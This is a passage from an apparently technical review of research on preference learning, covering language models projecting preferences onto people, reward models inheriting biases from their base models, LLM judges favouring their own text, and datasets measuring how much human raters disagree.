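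They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how likely it was that the model's data and the human data supported the same conclusion. The models averaged 0.38 on the four studies of individual thinking and 0.46 on the social psychology studies. So the newer models often failed to reproduce well-known human biases. But the 0.38 is an average across studies of false consensus, anchoring, framing and how people judge probabilities, so it doesn't measure how much any model projected.

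Even a separate score would be hard to interpret, because a model that gives every persona the same preference can look as if it doesn't project. Suppose all of a model's simulated participants choose to contest the ticket and estimate that 90% of people would contest it. This could be extreme projection, but the test would find no gap because nobody chose to pay.

Adding an age, a gender and a level of education to the personas slightly raised the overall score for nine of the ten models, by 0.03 on average. Mixing the ten models to create a more varied population lowered the average score to 0.33, compared with 0.40 for single models.

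Models may also be repeating the published results of these famous experiments from their training data. *HumanStudy-Bench* checks this for two of the other studies. One model identified the source of an experiment on moral judgement in only 5% of runs but reproduced its result almost perfectly. It identified a trust game in 65% of runs but reproduced it badly. At least in these two cases, recognising an experiment was neither necessary nor sufficient for imitating its participants.

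### Predicting how people gamble

A model can also project its way of choosing onto people. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this part of the inference with 9,831 pairs of gambles that people had already chosen between. A typical pair might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers compared both the people and the models with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays.

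When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's actual choices, so they were informative, but they made people look much more consistent than they are. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions didn't match either the rule (0.28) or people's choices (0.48) very closely.

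The prompt probably contributed to this result, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that took this description literally would predict the choice with the higher expected value. Models might predict less rational behaviour if the prompt described the person only as choosing between two gambles.

The researchers then gave the models the reverse problem, which is closer to inverse reinforcement learning. They took 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment and asked the models which ones gave stronger evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four sweets of other colours is good evidence that someone likes black sweets, but taking a bag that includes a black sweet is no evidence if it was the only bag available. In another version, the items were electric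 shocks. Choosing one shock over two is weak evidence of which shock the person minds least, because almost anyone would take fewer shocks.

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking of the 47 choices correlated with people's ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Both rankings were also close to those of a Bayesian learner that assumes people choose rationally with some noise. For sweets, the correlation with the learner's ranking was 0.98 for people and about 0.95 for GPT-4o. People and GPT-4o both seem to interpret people's choices as fairly rational, even though those choices often aren't.

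This assumption can distort an inferred preference. Suppose Ruth has a reliable recipe that is always worth 5 to her, and a difficult one that works half the time and is worth 12 when it works and nothing when it fails. The difficult recipe has an expected value of 6, but Ruth dislikes risk and cooks the reliable one. A learner that assumes she maximises expected value will conclude that the difficult dish is worth less than 10 to her even when it works. If the learner can later order that dish from a restaurant, where it never fails, it may decide not to, even though she would love it.

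### Projection or a learned stereotype?

GPT-4o chose in nearly the same way as it expected people to choose. When the prompt told it to make the choice itself, its answers correlated at 0.93 with the expected value rule, compared with 0.94 for its predictions about people. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways, models whose own choices followed the rule more closely also made predictions that followed it more closely.

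Projection would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. A model that reasons step by step about a gamble may calculate the expected value whoever is choosing, because that is the obvious calculation. It may also have learned from its training text that people are sensible. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes many mistakes from books and articles, which makes human thinking look better than it is. People hold a similar stereotype of each other. David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people expect others' risky choices to be closer to risk-neutral than their own.

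The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of a monkey. These predictions followed the expected value rule less closely than its predictions for men and women of various ages, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with about 0.97. They also correlated better with people's actual choices, at 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55. GPT-4o therefore seems to model people's choices separately from monkeys' choices, and its model of people is too rational.

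This only weakly favours the stereotype explanation, because a person who projects onto other people would also make an exception for a monkey. The speeding ticket is better evidence, because the models predicted that people would do the opposite of what the models themselves had chosen. That is easier to explain if the models had learned what a typical person does. Neither experiment was designed to separate the two explanations, and both could be true of the same model.

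The distinction affects what a developer should do, because replacing the model with one that has different tastes would change a projected preference but wouldn't remove a stereotype that both models had learned from much the same text. In the earlier sections' terms, the stereotype is closer to assuming that people resemble each other, since it gives everyone the choices of an imagined typical person.

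*PACIFIC* (2026) raises the same question about character, because it found that language models miss less socially admired traits when they read users' stated preferences. Suppose Omar writes that he wants dinners that need no effort and that he doesn't care whether his guests enjoy them. A model that made this mistake might plan for a busy host instead of an indifferent one. It could be projecting a considerate character that its developers trained into it, or have learned that people are usually considerate. It might also recognise the indifference but avoid acting on an unflattering description. That would be a bias in its answer rather than its belief, like the biased starting point in the snack experiment.

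### Models agree with each other more than with readers

If language models share leanings that people don't, agreement between models is poor evidence of what people want. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested for such leanings using 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made for their own purposes on 120 web pages. The researchers asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank every sentence on each page by importance, then kept the top fifth.

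Two readers may both highlight the opening sentences just because they come first. The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap that they would expect from the position and length of the sentences alone:

excess agreement = (shared sentences − expected shared sentences) / b

where b is the number of sentences that each side names. An excess of 0 means that knowing one side's choices doesn't help to predict the other's beyond position and length.

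| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with a second answer of its own | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Median pair among the 18 models | 0.093 |
| The model closest to readers, with readers | 0.047 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 come from rival companies, yet they agree about five times as much as two readers do. They are unusually close, but even a typical pair of models agrees 2.3 times as much as two readers. The smallest models agree only about as much as readers do, at 0.041. This suggests that the higher agreement comes with capability or recent training and isn't common to all language models.

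Newer models also agree more with readers. In an earlier version of the paper, Nakayashiki and Watanabe concluded that more capable models come to agree with each other but not with people. They withdrew that conclusion after testing it. Between models from 2024 and models from 2026, agreement with readers grew by a factor of 2.9, and agreement between models grew by a factor of 3.2, from 0.056 to 0.178. Unlike agreement between models, agreement with readers stopped at about the level that two readers reach with each other. No model detectably exceeded that level, including four released after the main analysis.

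That limit comes more from the readers than from the models. On the median page, which has 70 sentences, each reader or model picks 14. After adjusting for position and length, two readers share 0.6 sentences. Someone who knew the other readers' consensus would share 0.8 with a new reader, and the best model shares 0.7, which is already close to the most that any single answer for everybody could achieve. Most of the model's remaining disagreement with individual readers comes from the readers' disagreement with each other, which is the error of pooling.

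However, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 2.8 sentences with each other. Information about what readers like can't explain most of this overlap. The two models seem to have a common standard for what matters in a text, which readers as a group don't share.

Part of this common view may come from the instructions. The researchers gave every model the same request to rank sentences by importance, but gave the readers no task. One reader may have highlighted part of a recipe in order to cook it, while another may have highlighted a joke in it to send to a friend. The researchers wanted readers with no instructions because instructions could make people's choices more alike, but they could make the models' choices more alike too. Paraphrasing the request made little difference to GPT-5.4's answers, though the paraphrase still asked for much the same thing.

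The way sentences were chosen also affected measured agreement. The researchers kept each model's top-ranked sentences but took a random sample of each reader's highlights, since readers don't rank them. When they treated the models the same way as the readers, the gap between the two leading models' agreement and two readers' agreement fell from about 0.16 to 0.08. The models still agreed more, but the exact multiples shouldn't be taken too seriously.

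For AI feedback, shared leanings mean that several models provide less evidence than the same number of independent people. Suppose each of five labelling models has a 70% chance of picking the answer that users prefer. A majority vote will be right 84% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. In the second case, every vote will be unanimous and look more trustworthy than it is. Real models fall somewhere in between. The highlighting study doesn't show where, because picking important sentences is a different task from comparing answers, but it gives a reason to check for shared mistakes before treating agreement as confirmation. Shared leanings may also help explain why mixing ten models didn't produce a convincing human population.

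### When a judge likes its own text

Self-preference is a language model judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It is easy to confuse with projection, because both can make the model choose the wrong answer when it judges in place of a person.

Suppose a model prefers short recipes. If it compares two recipes from a cookbook and picks the short one for Ruth, who likes long explanations, it has projected its own preference onto her. It didn't write either recipe, so self-preference can't be the cause. Now suppose it compares its own recipe with an equally short one by Omar, and picks its own although Ruth prefers Omar's. It may favour its own recipe because it recognises the text or because the wording is familiar, and neither explanation requires any belief about what Ruth wants.

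Self-preference and projection often occur together because a model tends to write the way it favours, so its own answers contain many of the features it might project onto readers. To separate them, a researcher could ask one person to rewrite the model's recipe in another style and a second person to imitate the model's style. If the model, acting as judge, still favours the content it wrote, it shows self-preference. If it favours the imitation, it is responding to style, and if it also predicts that Ruth will like that style, it may be projecting.

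A judge model that favours its own text is also not always making a mistake, since users may prefer that text too. The error is how much more the judge favours it than users do. Developers sometimes try to avoid this problem by using one company's model to judge another's. That should remove the preference for the judge's own text, but it would leave any preferences the two models share.

### What a clean test would need

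To show that a language model projects its own preferences onto people, an experiment has to measure separately what the model prefers, what people prefer, and what the model predicts people prefer. It also needs enough items on which the model and people differ, because where they agree, a projected answer and a well-informed answer are the same.

The researcher could then fit

prediction = α + λ × (people's preference) + ρ × (model's preference)

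Here ρ is the projection coefficient from the experiments with people, and it would be 0 for a model that understood people perfectly. The value λ measures how closely the predictions follow people's actual preferences, so it would be 0 for a model that only reported its own taste.

Suppose a researcher collects 200 pairs of recipes in which 70% of people prefer one recipe to the other. The model itself prefers the majority's favourite in 100 pairs and the other recipe in the rest. If it names the majority's favourite in 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, its mistakes tend to match its own preferences. The researcher keeps the majority at 70% in every pair because otherwise the second group might contain closer decisions, which would be harder for anyone to predict.

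Even that result could come from a stereotype, if the text that shaped the model's taste also gave it a mistaken idea of people's tastes. The researcher could check for this by testing a second model with the opposite preferences on the same pairs. If each model makes most of its mistakes where people disagree with it, its own preferences are the likely cause, but if both make the same mistakes, a shared stereotype is more likely. Capable models tend to agree, so two with opposite tastes may be hard to find. The researcher could instead train two copies of one model to prefer different recipes, using examples that never mention what people like.

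The researcher should also measure the model's own preferences in separate conversations, without mentioning other people, and repeat each question in different words. In the highlighting study, GPT-4o's excess agreement with its own second answer was only 0.101, and unreliable measurements would make ρ look smaller than it is, as they did in the experiments with people.

The gambling study comes closest to this design. It recorded people's choices, models' choices and models' predictions for the same problems, so a researcher could examine only the problems on which a model and most people chose differently. But when the models chose for themselves, the prompts told them to maximise the money they received. Their choices may therefore show how well they followed an instruction, not what they preferred. Rerunning the study without that instruction would be an easy first test.

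## Experiments on reward models built from different language models

Reward models allow a more direct test. A researcher can train two of them on the same comparisons and change only the base model. If they infer different values, the comparisons can't be the reason. Christian and colleagues ran this test in January 2026.

### Ten public reward models

They began with ten reward models that other developers had published, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. All ten ranked highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

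The method came from an earlier study by several of the same people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to score every token, meaning every word or fragment of a word in the model's vocabulary, as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama about 128,000, so a computer can score them all, and nobody has to choose test answers that might favour one result. Two of the models came from the same developer, who had used the same preference data for both. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

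To measure this difference, the 2026 study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It grouped the answers with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled. The dictionary includes agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", which concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A model that simply favoured the word "love" would not show this reversal, because it would also rank "love" highly as the worst thing ever.

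The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the scores were normally distributed, a random score from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both groups, on average, had more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

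A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher in both cases, which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a moral view. Similarly, in the 2025 study, eight of the ten models gave more common words higher scores as answers to "the worst thing ever", even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

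The public models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. In 2025, Christian and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes with a regression that predicted how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens. Closeness on the leaderboard had a coefficient of 0.69, and sharing a base model added only 0.05. But the three large Gemma-based models were also the three highest-ranked in the sample, so the regression could hardly separate the effect of leaderboard rank from that of the base model.

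### The difference between two language models as a reward

If reward models inherit this leaning, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text, so the leaning existed before reward-model training.

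They also found a way to write the difference between two language models as a reward function. It starts from the last stage of RLHF, which balances high scores against a penalty for drifting. Let π₁ be the starting model's probability for an answer y, and let w be the weight of the penalty. The model that strikes the best balance gives each answer a probability of

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/w)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

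r(y) = w · (log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)) + constant

The second equation works for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, log π₂ − log π₁ is, apart from its scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw difference isn't very useful, because it can be enormous for answers that neither model would ever give. If a scrap of computer code has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, its log difference is 13.8. If "Freedom" has a probability of 10% under Gemma and 60% under Llama, its log difference is only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

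score = ½(π₁ + π₂) · (log π₂ − log π₁)

The code now scores about 0.000007 and "Freedom" about 0.63. To check the weighting, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. On questions they had not used in training, those ten words were the ten highest-scoring tokens.

In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model.

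The gap generally grew with model size, but the weighting may explain part of the increase. Suppose Llama is ten times as likely as Gemma to answer "Freedom". The score is 0.63 if the probabilities are 50% and 5%, and 1.20 if they are 95% and 9.5%. A larger model that concentrates its probability on one answer can therefore get a higher score even if the ratio is the same.

### Training on the same comparisons

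The controlled experiment used the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, which are similar in size. Christian and colleagues turned each into a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the same comparisons and settings. One dataset, Skywork, has about 77,000 comparisons. They took samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another, Unified Feedback. They went through the data twice and saved a copy of the model every 1,000 training steps.

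With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, then stopped narrowing before it closed. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

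The final gap depended on the amount of data but little on the choice of dataset. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma.

Results from other models suggest that this isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on Skywork and persisted with 106,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer had added a term to the training objective to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

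Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of additional weights. This takes less compute than training the whole network, but it could leave more of the base model's biases in place. The published training curves also cover only one version of the question.

A reward model can inherit useful abilities from its base model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from several base models and found that those built on Qwen2.5 7B were particularly good at recognising correct answers to maths problems. They beat reward models built on Llama models ten times their size. Qwen itself is also good at maths. A reward model needs some knowledge from its base model to judge answers, and the training that supplies this knowledge may also supply the leanings.

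### Why the gap might persist

The remaining gap could mean that the base model's leaning is strong enough to resist evidence against it. It could also mean that the preference data contains little evidence either way, since people who compare answers about tax forms and Python code reveal little about whether they think freedom is greater than love. In that case, the leaning would persist because training had barely tested it.

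The second explanation seems at least partly right, insofar as ordinary comparisons rarely set the two kinds of value against each other, though the early narrowing shows that the data carry some information about them. A researcher could test this by adding a few thousand comparisons between an answer that stresses independence and one that stresses relationships. If the gap then closed quickly, the earlier data had carried too little information. If it didn't, the leaning would be more worrying, because collecting relevant data wouldn't be enough to correct it.

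The experiment also measures how far two learners differ from each other, not how far either differs from people. If people on average care more about love than freedom, the Gemma-based model could be closer to them. The 2025 study included a human comparison, with 1.8 million judgements from 12,515 users of a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. Those users aren't a representative sample, but their judgements could give some idea of which reward model is further from people.

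### From single words to full replies

Developers don't train chatbots mainly on one-word answers to grand questions. Christian and colleagues' 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. However, an algorithm had optimised these strings to score well, so they aren't much like the replies that a reward model normally rates.

Small changes in the task can greatly affect results, even with full sentences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, asked reward models which of two situations was more pleasant. One model with a high RewardBench score chose correctly 42% of the time when the prompt asked a fixed, general question, and 69% when it asked for a pleasant situation. The 42% result came largely from the wording, though it could be mistaken for a strange set of values. The 54 questions about the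 best and worst things protect against quirks of phrasing, but they all ask for the same kind of answer.

The best evidence on complete replies concerns style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more likely each of 4,800 replies to real users' requests was under one language model than under nine others. A high value means the reply is typical of that model. The paper compared these values with the scores from five reward models. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was about 0.1, or about 1% of the variation in the reward rankings. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation.

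This shows that reward models respond to the style of particular language models, but it doesn't show that they inherit this response from their base model. The ten language models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. One of the five reward models was built on DeBERTa, which is from none of these families, yet its average correlation was 0.10, similar to the others. Fein and colleagues suggest that the preference data may be responsible, because popular datasets contain many answers written by models from these families. They also cite Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank answers from their own lineage slightly higher, which fits inheritance better than it fits the preference data explanation.

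Another of their tests comes closer to measuring a difference in values. Two of the reward models shared a training pipeline but had different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the Llama-based model favoured agreeing with the user 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the Qwen-based one. The researchers tested each reward model only on questions it got right without the suggestion, so ignorance of the answer can't explain the mistakes. But the two models may have been tested on different questions, and the answers were short and factual. A full test of inherited values would train several reward models from each base on the same comparisons, then have them score realistic replies that express different values but are equally accurate and similar in style.

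### The pull of the starting model

A base model's leanings can also survive in a chatbot whose reward model is perfect, because the penalty for drifting protects them too. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, work this out for a choice between two answers. Let p₁ be the starting model's probability of giving the first answer instead of the second, and let q be the share of people who prefer the first. If the reward model captures q exactly and the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained model gives the first answer with probability

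p₂ = p₁q / (p₁q + (1 − p₁)(1 − q))

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two answers. A model that starts by giving that answer 20% of the time ends at 37%, and one that starts at 80% ends at 90%. Only a model that starts at 50% ends at 70%. If the starting model never gives an answer, no reward can make the trained model give it.

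Weakening the penalty reduces this pull but creates another distortion. With a weight of 0.1, the model that started at 20% would end at 99.9%, so the minority's favourite would almost disappear. That might be fine for a question with one right answer, but not if the aim is to reflect how people's preferences are divided.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety. In theory, the trained model's probabilities then match the reward model's preferences exactly. On its own, this term doesn't produce natural text, so their practical version keeps the penalty for answers to which the starting model gives very low probability. This version reduced a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta.

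*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), by Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, provides evidence that the starting model matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using two training methods. They then asked each model what a speaker would say to someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. They used a noisily rational choice model to infer, from choices among phrases such as "not amazing", how much weight each language model put on being informative and on being kind.

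Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did with both datasets and both methods. Training on a dataset that emphasised harmlessness also led to more weight on kindness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and most of the differences between the base models remained at the end. The reinforcement learning runs all used the same reward model, so differences between reward models can't explain the gap in those runs. But Murthy and colleagues went through the preference data only once, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

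When a chatbot and its reward model are built from the same base model, the two effects add up. Suppose people are evenly divided between an answer about freedom and one about love, but the starting model gives the freedom answer 80% of the time. With a perfect reward model and a penalty weight of 1, the trained model stays at 80%. If the reward model has inherited enough of the same leaning to treat the even split as 60% to 40% in favor of freedom, the trained model ends at 86%. The method from Xiao and colleagues would at best bring it down to 60%, because it matches the reward model's preferences rather than people's.

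Developers could try to avoid this by using a reward model from a different lineage, but Malik and colleagues found that this can make the chatbot worse. They used 17 reward models to train the same language model, and its scores on standard tests fell significantly when the reward model came from a different branch of post-training, even though both branches started from the same pretrained Llama model. They didn't try reward models from other families, which divide text into different tokens and are harder to combine.

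## Data on how much people's preferences differ

Pooling everyone's comparisons does little harm if people want similar things. Several datasets now record who made each judgement, so researchers can check how often people disagree. People disagree a lot, but that alone doesn't show that their preferences differ, because people also choose carelessly or have no firm view.

### Two ways to get a 60–40 split

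Suppose 100 guests each choose a bowl of stew, and 60 choose hot over mild. The guests might all be alike, each with a 60% chance of choosing hot on any night, or 60 of them might always choose hot and the other 40 always mild. With only one choice from each guest, a reward model gets the same data in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it will give hot stew a reward about 0.4 higher than mild. That difference is accurate for every guest in the first case but for none in the second, because each guest there always makes the same choice.

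More data can separate the two explanations:

| What the researcher measures | Identical noisy people | Two firm groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing hot, one choice each | 60% | 60% |
| Same person gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% |
| Two people from the same group agree | 52% | 100% |
| Two people from different groups agree | 52% | 0% |
| Best prediction of a known person's next choice | 60% | 100% |

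The 52% is the chance that two independent choices match (0.6² + 0.4²). The last row assumes that the researcher has seen at least one earlier choice by the same person. If the guests are alike, this history doesn't improve the prediction, and the best strategy is to predict hot every time.

Comparing groups reveals differences in people's preferences only if the researcher groups people by something related to those preferences. Suppose half the guests come from a town where 80% always choose hot, and half from a town where 40% do. Two guests from the same town agree 60% of the time on average, and two from different towns agree 44% of the time. If the researcher groups the same guests by month of birth instead, both figures will be about 52%. Finding no difference between groups therefore doesn't show that individuals want the same thing.

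Some methods assume in advance how much people's preferences differ. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true preference and estimates how reliably each person identifies it. If the guests belonged to two groups with firm preferences, such a method could treat the 40 who like mild stew as consistently wrong.

### Preferences around the world

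*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations that 1,500 recruited English speakers, born in 75 countries, had with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100.

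The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one's answers beat the others'. The ranking depended on who was judging. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans than overall, and one Mistral model was seven places higher among people in Africa. But rankings also differed quite a bit between random samples of 100 people, so a shift of a few places in one region could be noise. A model may also rank low in a region because people there ask about topics it handles badly. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by finding people who had asked the same question. One such cluster, about whether God exists, included seven religious and seven non-religious people. Across these clusters, people still differed in which answers they preferred.

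No model came close to satisfying everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting a person's highest rating when it appeared with three others. Chance would give 25%, so people had some tastes in common, but most of the time they preferred another answer. In a survey before the conversations, people mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness are important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations between 14 and 16. They seemed to differ most on whether a model should reflect their own values, which got an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

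Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, controlled the topics by giving people the same prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four answers to choose from. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had prepared the other three so that two expressed opposing values and one was balanced. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from international research on values:

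- traditional or religious values against secular, rational ones
- survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, against self-expression, which emphasises individual autonomy

The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. Most people's averages were near the middle, but a substantial share in every country leaned towards each combination of values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

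Some of the variation between people is probably noise. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two contrasts, each person saw about seven prompts for each. The scores of people who picked at random among the three prepared answers would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so some of them would look traditional and others secular. Splitting each person's choices into two halves and comparing the scores would show how much of the variation is stable.

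The same researchers also released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Researchers can use the dataset to compare people on the same answers and to test whether a person's earlier choices predict later ones.

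### Judgements about safety

People also often disagree about whether the same answer is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans to assess 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and other policy problems, and a yes to any of them counted as a rating of "unsafe". After the researchers removed 19 people for poor work, about 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The raters' majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations.

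The crowd seems to have applied a more lenient standard than the experts, or to have missed problems that the experts knew to look for. In 30% of the conversations the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes can't easily explain this gap, because individual slips among 104 raters should mostly cancel out, and there is no obvious reason they would favour one side.

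*GRASP* (2023) used this dataset to test whether people agree more within demographic groups than across them. It measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, then divides agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means group members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The highest reported ratios were 1.07 for gender (men) and 1.14 for race or ethnicity (Latine raters). The ratio for White men was 1.26. To check whether such ratios could arise by chance, *GRASP* uses permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the ratio.

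People in the same demographic group can also agree little with each other. In another of *GRASP*'s comparisons, people between 30 and 50 agreed less with each other (0.089) than with people of other ages (0.104). People between 18 and 30 agreed more with each other, but still only at 0.115. Age seems to leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

Newer data show a similar pattern. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI, chosen to be mostly borderline, on a scale from 0 to 100. The content of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

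The 2% means that these traits poorly predict how someone will judge a request, not that people nearly agree. When Li and colleagues adapted safety models to individual raters, the predictions improved significantly, which suggests that individuals differ in stable ways. Some of that stability may come from how people use the scale, though, since one person's 60 may express the same concern as another's 80.

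In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged each scenario. People in different demographic groups were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a given trait, though people within each group could still have differed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed about safety in mental health conversations because they used different frameworks to judge it, not because of their demographics.

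### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets used to train reward models. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, across about 12,000 pairs. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. On the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

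The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
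| An error in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. The table makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the people who had judged them. When three of the researchers classified the same examples independently, their agreement on the full set of causes was only 0.59 and 0.58.

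People with identical preferences could also produce this much disagreement. If four people each have an 88% chance of picking the better answer, they will all agree only 60% of the time. Unclear requests can also cause disagreement. One example asked the model to pretend to be a database server. Two people might want the same thing from such a request but interpret it differently. Each person's interpretation is a hidden context, meaning that it affects their judgement but isn't in the learner's data.

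The researchers also tested whether a reward model's scores reflect how divided people are. They trained one to predict HelpSteer2 scores, using the majority's judgements. When people agreed on a pair, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was almost as large when people disagreed: 1.22 when they were divided and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. For pairs that most people considered tied, it was 0.86.

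### Asking the same person twice

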